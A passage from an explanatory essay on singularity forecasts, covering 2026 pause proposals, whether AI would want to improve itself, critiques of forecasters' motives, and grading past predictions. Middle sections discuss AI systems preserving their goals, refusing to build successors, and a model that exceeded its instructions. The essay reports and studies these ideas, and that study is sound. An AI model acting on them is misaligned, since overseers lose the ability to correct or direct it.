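Between the two pauses, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal regardless of what its rivals did. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta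 implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

The companies promised to admit outside evaluators, which is the least demanding measure. Evaluators can discover a danger and make it harder to hide, but a company can admit them and continue at full speed. Coordination on pace would slow companies down, but no company can do it alone. Even executives who meant their warnings would face this problem, so their sincerity is a separate question.

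A person can support restraint in general without supporting a particular pause. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours significant effort on restraint, but argues that the trade-offs can count against the options actually available, even while a serious risk remains. Someone who does not support a proposed pause may therefore take the danger as seriously as those who do.

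### What governments did in 2026

The US government could have imposed the common restraint that the employees asked for, but President Trump refused. By mid-September, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that he had rejected other limits, and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His position is close to the consensus Chalmers heard at West Point, though a later government could reverse his position.

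On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not require any company to slow down. The accord may make accidents less likely, and auditors who learn to examine AI companies would be useful if governments later wanted to verify a slowdown.

China is the rival that American supporters of the competition argument usually have in mind. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. The two governments evidently think they share some dangers, which Vinge's argument and the discussion at West Point both leave out. But neither the channel nor the talks limit what either country may build.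 The premise about verification is the hardest to remove, and talks could begin to address it without resolving it.

These events support a modified version of the competition argument. Fear of rivals did not prevent every pause, although Vinge's wording implies it would. But it discouraged promises to stop alone and left even the people who wanted a slower pace waiting for an agreement that nobody had yet made.

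### Whether a machine would want to improve itself

If people do continue, the decision may eventually pass to the machines. Many forecasts assume that the machines will want to become more intelligent. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives the classic argument for this assumption. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with greater ability, so a system that pursues a goal has a reason to improve itself even if nobody gave it that desire. For example, a chess program that wanted to win would benefit from better code in every later game. Omohundro thought such drives would appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless their designers counteracted them.

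*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. It adds that they need not change in ways people would like.

Omohundro also argued that a machine would try to keep its goals, because if they changed, nothing might be left to pursue the current ones. This can conflict with self-improvement, since a redesign might change the goals by accident.

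The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable successor would threaten an existing AI in the same way that a superhuman AI threatens people. If an AI could not be sure that its successor would share its goals, it would have good reason not to build one. This is the kind of motivational defeater Chalmers had in mind when he suggested that machines might see that successors were not in their interests.

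Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that a machine that edits its own code could create a rival even if it remains the same machine. The modified system might have different goals, and it would then want to keep those rather than return to the old ones. He allowed that a machine might be able to predict such a change and stop just before it, but doubted that it could rely on doing so.

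The more a machine stands to gain from building a successor, the less the danger that the successor will have different goals should deter it. Suppose the machine acts only to maximize how much of its goal it can expect to achieve, and that a successor with different goals would achieve none of it. If the successor would be 10 percent more effective, the machine should build it only if the chance that it keeps the goals is above 91 percent. If the successor would be ten times as effective, any chance above 10 percent is enough. A small risk can therefore be enough to prevent gradual improvement, even when the same machine may accept a much larger risk for a single large improvement.

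The risk also accumulates with each improvement. With a 95 percent chance of keeping its goals each time, the machine in this example would accept every 10 percent improvement. After 49 generations, enough for a hundredfold gain, the chance that the original goals had survived would be only about 8 percent. A machine that gave more weight to avoiding failure than to the average result would stop much sooner. A machine whose goal was modest and almost achieved would also stop much sooner, because improvement would offer little in return for the risk.

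A machine could improve itself without changing its goals by obtaining faster chips or running more copies of itself, and it might be able to prove that certain changes to its code were safe. Salib's argument applies mainly to training a new system whose goals nobody can check in advance. It would no longer apply once machines learned to pass on their goals reliably.

Salib said on the Lawfare podcast that he would expect less danger from recursive self-improvement if AIs could understand its risks before they could carry it out. If they could improve themselves first, they might do so without realising there was a reason to hesitate.

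The comparison with people also weakens Salib's conclusion. Many AI researchers already have the reason to stop that he gives machines, because they fear that a superhuman machine would not share their values, but so far they have continued to build more capable machines. If several AIs were competing, each might fear its own successor and still build one because it feared the others' successors more.

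### Doubts about the drives themselves

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether one can infer a wish for self-improvement. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory to examine what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that such an agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and leave more options open later. He finds no such general bias toward self-improvement or gathering resources.

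This is a problem for Omohundro, who expects machines with almost any goal to improve themselves. Gallow's results also give Salib some support, since a machine that wants to keep its desires and avoid gambles has two reasons to be wary of an unpredictable successor. But greater ability often opens more options, so the preference for options might lead some machines to improve themselves anyway.

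Real developers do not choose a machine's desires at random, which limits what Gallow's result can predict about any particular system. They train AI to be useful, and AI research is one of the things they most want it to do. An obedient system with no interest of its own in improvement would still help build its successor if its developers asked. Claude already does a good deal of this work at Anthropic. For the near future, then, the forecast can hold without Omohundro's drive, as long as machines are obedient and people want to continue.

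Machines could interrupt this process by refusing to build their successors. Their developers would probably treat refusal as a fault and train it away, or replace the system with a more willing one. This selection works against Salib's defeater, because the systems that remain in use would be those that did not object. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers are far from fully controlling what a system will do, but that model exceeded its instructions, which is not evidence that a model would refuse to build a successor.

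Chalmers thought a singularity might well be inevitable if the first superhuman AI greatly valued creating still more intelligent ones. If other superhuman systems existed before such an AI, however, they might control it and block the path to superintelligence. A forecaster who relies on a single AI with this motive therefore has to show that it would come first or that the others could not contain it.

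Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who commented on Chalmers's paper, proposed arranging such control deliberately. People would build an "AI Nanny", a superhuman system that would prevent anyone from creating others until people understood the risks. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that it would work. A nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but he was not sure that countries could organise one. He also warned that if a single breakaway project finished before the nanny was ready, the result might be worse than if nobody had tried to build a nanny.

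## What the motives of forecasters and critics prove

A forecaster's argument may depend on assumptions about motives, such as that companies will want to pay for better machines or that machines will want to improve themselves. Critics also question the forecaster's own motives, saying that he predicts a singularity because he is afraid of dying, has something to sell or belongs to a movement. Even if they are right about his motives, his prediction could still be true or false.

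### Faith, money and ideology

In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan called the singularity movement a cult. He noted that Kurzweil reportedly intended to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his dead father. When they debated in 2008, Horgan found Kurzweil "all too sincere", but he later began to wonder whether Kurzweil had stopped believing and was only trying to sell his books, lectures, health supplements, courses and films.

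Scholars have developed the religious comparison in more detail. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci found that the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec share a pattern with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and people receive new bodies. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of living on as software with belief in resurrection. In both cases, it is unclear whether the one who wakes up would be the person who died or only a copy. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued in 2012 that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith rather than argument or evidence.

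*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains why Kurzweil attracts this criticism. He extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, treats the spread of order as the purpose of technological change, and calls the singularity our "destiny". In a documentary, he answered "Not yet" when an interviewer asked him whether God exists.

Critics more often accuse forecasters of commercial motives now that many of the boldest forecasts come from people who run AI companies. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and so have to manage investors' expectations.

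In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the AI industry, traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, to several overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, whose followers hope to take people beyond their biological limits. Gebru and Torres argued that much of these movements' outlook came from twentieth-century eugenics.

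### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. An umbrella seller has a selfish reason to forecast rain, but the forecast may still be right. Even if Kurzweil believed in the singularity only because he feared death, it could still happen. A forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't disprove it either, since an accurate warning about a large asteroid would also sound apocalyptic.

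Horgan had a better argument, which did not depend on Kurzweil's character or on whether he had something to sell. Kurzweil had claimed that the brain must be far simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. His objection is reasonable because a short genome can produce a brain that is very hard to understand.

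io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* also mixes the two kinds of argument. Its author distrusts predictions that resemble religious myths, but goes on to give examples from history. Penicillin saved lives and led to resistant bacteria, and industry made people richer and polluted their cities. These examples count against a future without problems. They don't count against a future that arrives very quickly.

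Bringsjord and colleagues avoided the fallacy by concluding only that people who believed in the singularity lacked good grounds, not that it would never happen. Anyone can check that conclusion by examining the grounds believers offer. Economists have since added to those grounds by building growth models and comparing them with data from AI companies.

Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of their historical account, that engineers can test a product with a stated purpose but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. If the historical account is right, it is a reason to ask whom AGI is meant to benefit, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can build it.

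The charge that a forecast is religious is more damaging when the forecast relies on faith in place of a premise. Much of Kurzweil's reason for calling the singularity inevitable is his belief that the universe has a purpose. Without that belief, he has only a trend that may or may not continue. Bostrom avoids this problem because, as Fisher and Severini explain, he says only that radical change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

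Critics have interests too, so if motive were enough reason to reject a view, we would have to reject almost every view about AI. Horgan made his name with *The End of Science*, a 1996 book arguing that the age of great discoveries was over, and a singularity would undermine that thesis. Marc Andreessen dismissed those who warn about AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", but he invests in AI companies that strict regulation might hurt. An academic without access to huge computers might also prefer to believe that huge computers aren't enough.

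### When motive does count

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take their word for something. Readers can check Chalmers's argument without trusting him, because he states its premises. But the head of an AI laboratory who says that human-level AI is close may be relying on unreleased models or on intuition, which outsiders can't inspect. Forecasts often require this kind of trust. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that forecasts with dates rested almost entirely on expert judgment.

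A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive soon. Suppose also that a laboratory head would say "soon" with a probability of 0.9 if that were true and 0.6 if it were false, because investors like to hear it either way. Out of 1,000 cases, AI is close in 200, and the head says so in 180 of them. In the other 800, the head says so in 480. The statement is therefore true in 180 of the 660 cases in which the head says it, so the listener's estimate should rise only from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

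Now suppose the head issues a warning that would damage the company. If the probability of such a warning is 0.3 when AI is close and 0.05 when it isn't, then out of 1,000 cases the listener hears it in 60 where AI is close and 40 where it isn't. The warning therefore raises the probability that AI is close from 20 percent to 60 percent. The table adds other possibilities. All the probabilities are invented.

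| What the laboratory head does | Probability if AI is close | Probability if it is not | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "soon" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Does not say "soon" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Gives a warning that hurts the company | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Gives a warning that helps the company | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% |

Self-interest weakens the statement in the first row but doesn't make it worthless. It makes the statement in the second row more informative, because it would be significant if people with a strong motive to say "soon" stopped saying it.

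Repeated forecasts add less evidence when the forecasters share a motive. If five laboratory heads said "soon" independently, with the probabilities in the first row, the 20 percent would rise to about 65 percent. But if all five say it because they need the same investors, the other four forecasts add almost no evidence to the first.

### Whether warnings hurt the companies that give them

People disagree about whether a leader's warning belongs in the third row or the fourth. A warning can invite regulation, put off customers and drive away staff who don't want to be involved. But saying that a product might endanger humanity also implies that it is powerful, which can help advertise it. Andreessen's "self-interested opportunists" were chief executives who, he said, would make more money if regulation protected established companies from new competitors. According to Fisher and Severini,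 the policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Congress that people in policy circles often treat talk of AGI as science fiction or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at large technology companies pursue it quite seriously.

What a speaker asks for is evidence of motive. Amodei's September essay asked the whole industry to coordinate its pace, and a slowdown that binds everyone might keep the leading companies ahead. His commitment to admit outside evaluators regardless of what rivals did is somewhat better evidence, because the evaluators might find something embarrassing. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence, since American rules require companies to describe their risks to investors.

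Actions that cost money are harder to explain as publicity. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that its managers were really worried about the model's behaviour, but a company could worry about that without expecting a singularity.

People who leave a company have less to gain from promoting it. Hinton quit Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, so his warnings are hard to dismiss as marketing for an employer. He has, however, attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI largely to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

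A sincere forecaster can also be wrong. If Hinton would have become equally worried whether or not superhuman AI was near, listeners could learn something about him from his warning, but nothing about the date. The probabilities in the table have to allow for honest mistakes as well as dishonesty.

### Testing whether forecasters expect to be saved

If forecasters hope to escape death, as critics charge, the dates they give should tend to fall just before the end of their own lives, which researchers can test. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed this pattern as a law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau.

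AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Maes, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers and compared them with the years the predictors would turn 70. The years reportedly matched in every case, but Kelly said nobody had kept the data, so nobody can check the result.

Armstrong and Sotala carried out a better test using 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards and gathered from the literature by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually by taking the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of those, or 22 percent, put human-level AI within five years before or after the expected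 death.

They didn't calculate how many would fall there by chance, which makes the 22 percent harder to interpret. If the differences were spread evenly over 60 years, a ten-year window would contain about 17 percent of them, so the result is close to what we would expect if forecasters weren't thinking about their deaths. An earlier write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, gave a lower figure of 6 out of 37, or about 16 percent.

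AI Impacts later tried a different method on an edited version of the data. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive just before their own deaths, 30-year-olds would expect it in about 50 years and 70-year-olds in about 10, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which years spent in the field had no significant effect on the dates they predicted. Years in the field are only a rough stand-in for age, and the comparison included only about 200 people.

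These tests concern human-level AI, which wouldn't necessarily keep anyone alive. AI Impacts points out that the law might still apply to uploading or to a singularity, which are more directly connected with survival. Kurzweil, born in 1948, may be an example. He predicts a singularity in 2045, when he would be 97, and that date fits his plan to stay healthy until technology can keep him alive. But one case can't establish a general tendency, and having a motive wouldn't make his date wrong.

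Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. Researchers may have a professional motive for choosing such dates, since a date about 20 years off makes their work seem relevant but arrives too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their careers. The pattern could also have an innocent cause, since 20 years is a natural guess for something that seems possible but that nobody yet knows how to do.

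### Inside and outside the industry

If commercial interest shapes forecasts, people who work on AGI should expect it sooner than people who don't. Armstrong and Sotala seemed to find no difference between experts and others, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had mistakenly used a column recording how people reached their predictions rather than whether they were experts. Kurzweil and Good were among those who appeared in both groups. The test of lifespans didn't rely on this column. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again.

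| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is large. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* put the AGI researchers' median predicted date about two decades earlier.

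Such a gap can arise without anyone being dishonest. Suppose that 10 percent of students expect AGI soon and that they are nine times as likely as the others to join an AGI laboratory. Half the people in the laboratory will then expect AGI soon, even though none of them has exaggerated or learned anything new. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to think the subject worth discussing in public, as a reader of *AI timeline predictions* observed.

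Researchers may also be overoptimistic about their own projects, or they may know something others don't. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers all these explanations plausible. Futurists had no special access to laboratories but were nearly as optimistic as AGI researchers, which suggests that temperament or selection explains at least part of the gap.

More recent surveys give only a partial answer. Grace and colleagues compared researchers in industry and academia. The median respondent in each group gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. Industry researchers gave slightly higher chances to good outcomes, but the survey found no clear link between where respondents worked and the date they expected. People in industry were also less likely to respond, so those most committed to building AGI may be missing from the results.

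The wording of the question mattered much more. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every *job* until 2116, 69 years later. The two questions seem to ask nearly the same thing, so a critic who wants to explain an early date should check how the question was worded before questioning the forecaster's motives.

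In interviews from August and September 2025, Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample is small, as only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, many of them through personal contacts. It is also hard to tell whether the two groups differ because of their interests or because of the information they have. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to restrict models that could do AI research to internal use. If they are right, company employees will increasingly see evidence that is unavailable to academics.

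If insiders' forecasts come from learning things first rather than from motive, outsiders should later move toward them. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. This shift fits that explanation, but ChatGPT came out between the surveys and gave everyone the same new evidence.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that company leaders were predicting AGI in two to five years. It acknowledges that these leaders want to promote their work and raise money, but argues against ignoring them, because they know the most about the next generation of systems.

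The best comparison is with people who have no professional stake in AI. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on other questions. Under a demanding definition of AGI, and assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The company leaders' dates are much earlier, so self-interest or private knowledge may well explain some of their confidence. But the superforecasters, who had no AI company to promote, expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

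## How past forecasts have turned out

A forecaster's track record is usually a better guide to reliability than their motives. But singularity forecasts have only a short record, because few included dates and some of those dates have not yet passed.

### What grading requires

Grading a forecast requires a date on which to check it and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as success. Someone other than the author should do the grading, because the author may judge the forecast by what he meant rather than what he wrote. Graders also need a baseline for comparison, because a forecaster can be right many times without knowing anything about AI. A person who has predicted every year since 1966 that no ultraintelligent machine would appear in the next twelve months has been right about sixty times, and will be wrong only in the year one appears.

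Writing a good criterion for judging a forecast takes some work. In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. Under their rules, three judges hold two-hour typed conversations with the computer and with three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as human as at least two of the people. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes, so this result would not win the bet.

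Graders often evaluate probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.01, and someone who gave it a 5 percent chance scores 0.90.

Vague wording can lead some readers to judge a prediction true and others to judge it false. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computation would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Volunteers later graded this prediction from 1 for true to 5 for false. Their answers had a standard deviation of 1.7, where an even split between 1 and 5 would have given 2. "Everywhere" could mean every country or only the rich ones, and Kurzweil gave no number for "rarely".

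Some forecasters' predictions cannot be graded. When Luu graded a group of well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions*, he found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score and Buckminster Fuller's too few. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to test.

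Forecasts that depend on conditions can also be hard to test. Armstrong and Sotala treat plans as a separate type of prediction, which claims that a certain method, such as building an AI by scanning a brain, will work if people try it. Nobody can say that a plan has failed until someone has carried it out. Chalmers's argument also has a condition, "absent defeaters", so if a government banned advanced AI, the absence of superintelligence would not count against it.

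### The dated predictions

| Forecast | Year made | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine before 2001, more probably than not | 1966 | failed |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 1993 | cannot be graded as worded |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | open |
| Yudkowsky: a singularity by 2021 | 1996 | failed |
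| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 2002 (terms of the bet) | open |
| Kurzweil: a singularity in 2045 | 2005 | open, but not gradable as worded |
| Chalmers: human-level AI before 2040 would be a surprise | 2010 | open |

Good's prediction is the easiest to grade, because he required a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities, and nobody built one in the twentieth century. He had claimed only a better than even chance, so a single miss doesn't discredit him. If he meant 60 percent, his Brier score is 0.36 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for someone who had no idea and said 50 percent.

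Yudkowsky's predicted date passed without a singularity in any of the usual senses of the word. He chose the date as a teenager and later disowned much of what he had written at that age.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nobody had created it by 2023, but he had predicted only the means. If somebody builds such a machine in 2028 with the kinds of chips and training methods that companies already had in 2023, his defenders will be able to say he was right. He also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is easier to check. It did not happen before 2005, and four years of that window remain.

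Kurzweil defined his singularity by a quantity. He wrote that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He based this figure on calculations per second, so enough computers would fulfil the forecast even if human life went on much as before. There is no other agreed unit for checking the claim.

Shorter-term forecasts by people in the industry have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025 as mostly false, noting that AI's uneven abilities made the statement hard to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, wrongly predicted that his company would have AGI by the end of that year and offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could,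 which is an unusual definition but easy to check.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to be proved wrong and gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. The author credits Anthropic for committing to a date but wishes the company had also predicted intermediate milestones, so that people could check sooner whether the prediction was on track.

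### Kurzweil graded by himself and by others

Kurzweil has published far more predictions with specific dates than the others, most of them about technology in general. In 2010, he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, together 86 percent, and 3 as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote a study of AI predictions, asked volunteers to grade the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he reported that they judged roughly half of the predictions right and half wrong. Armstrong considered this pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead.

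He repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, each volunteer received them in random order, with grades given on a five-point scale. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 grades in all. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

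Kurzweil and the volunteers graded the same book's predictions for 2009, so the gap between his score of 86 percent and theirs of about half comes largely from how each interpreted the predictions. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil knew what he had meant, while others had to guess, and most wrong guesses would make a prediction look false. Vague predictions also left room for a generous reading, and Kurzweil read his own more generously than others did.

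Predictions with several parts are also hard to grade. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that computers would be embedded in walls, furniture, clothing, jewellery and bodies. Graders may disagree about whether this came true, because most of the list has come about but few people own computerised furniture. If a prediction has four parts and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, the whole has only a 41 percent chance. One reader who required every part to be basically right put Kurzweil's score for 2009 at 10 to 20 percent.

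The volunteers were unanimous on five of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, all of which they judged false and which concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. Many of his mistakes came from one wrong idea about virtual reality, so they were not independent.

Some of Ray Kurzweil's supporters think the events he predicts will happen, but later than he expects. One commenter gave a 25 percent chance that things take twice as long as he predicts. Kurzweil set the 2045 date for the singularity forty years in advance, so doubling the wait would move it to 2085. A regular delay is hard to test for because most of his predictions concern technologies that will stay in use once they arrive, so his score will rise with time whether or not the delay is regular. Predictions can also come true for the wrong reason. He expected most meetings to be remote by 2019, and they became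 so in 2020 because of a pandemic.

### Grading the sceptics

Chalmers's remark that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades of 2010 is mildly sceptical, and the forecast runs until 2040. It has the same weakness as Vinge's window, since neither man said how surprised he would be. Aaronson's guess of many centuries is harder to grade, because nobody now alive could confirm it, though the arrival of human-level AI could refute it at any time.

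Some sceptics' claims about the near future have turned out badly. Naam's claim that nobody would fund much work on strong AI proved wrong within a few years. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who expects slow progress, published a larger set of testable predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, with dates up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his annual assessment of them. He grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but he announced the dates and the yearly checks in advance.

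*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. The date is specific, but people could disagree about whether the forecast came true because "meaningfully" is vague, like Kurzweil's "rarely". In August 2026, Claude already did most of the work on about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. Some people could call that meaningful self-improvement, while others could require self-sustaining acceleration.

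### Expert panels and AI benchmarks

Organised panels avoid many of these problems, because the organisers write the criteria and grade the answers. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved.

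Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
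| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the last line, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the specialists' 0.84, where a guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

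Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat forecasts that assumed no change, or forecasts that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which made the no-change forecasts hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

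The Institute's later panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed. The jump is less impressive than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them.

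In the spring of 2026, the panel predicted METR's time horizon for the end of the year, this time for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

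Mathematics may provide the most striking case. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer can check. If the proof stands, it came 14 years before the panel's deadline. The forecast would still score well, at 0.16, because the experts had thought the event more likely than not. The same issue calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing, so even an AI that helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis would not satisfy Good's definition.

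Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever a leader promised in six months would take six to 18. Todd has a stake in the result because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also marked his own estimates for 2026 as too low.

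### Where the expected dates stand now

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the latest results. Each time, the researchers estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Date for every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|
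| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Grace and colleagues put the 2022 date one year later. The wait shortened by 27 years, of which eight are time that has passed and 19 reflect a change of opinion. A wait of 18 years also falls within the range of 16 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found common in older predictions. The date for automating every *occupation* was still 2098, and the organisers could not fully explain the gap.

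The survey's results appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

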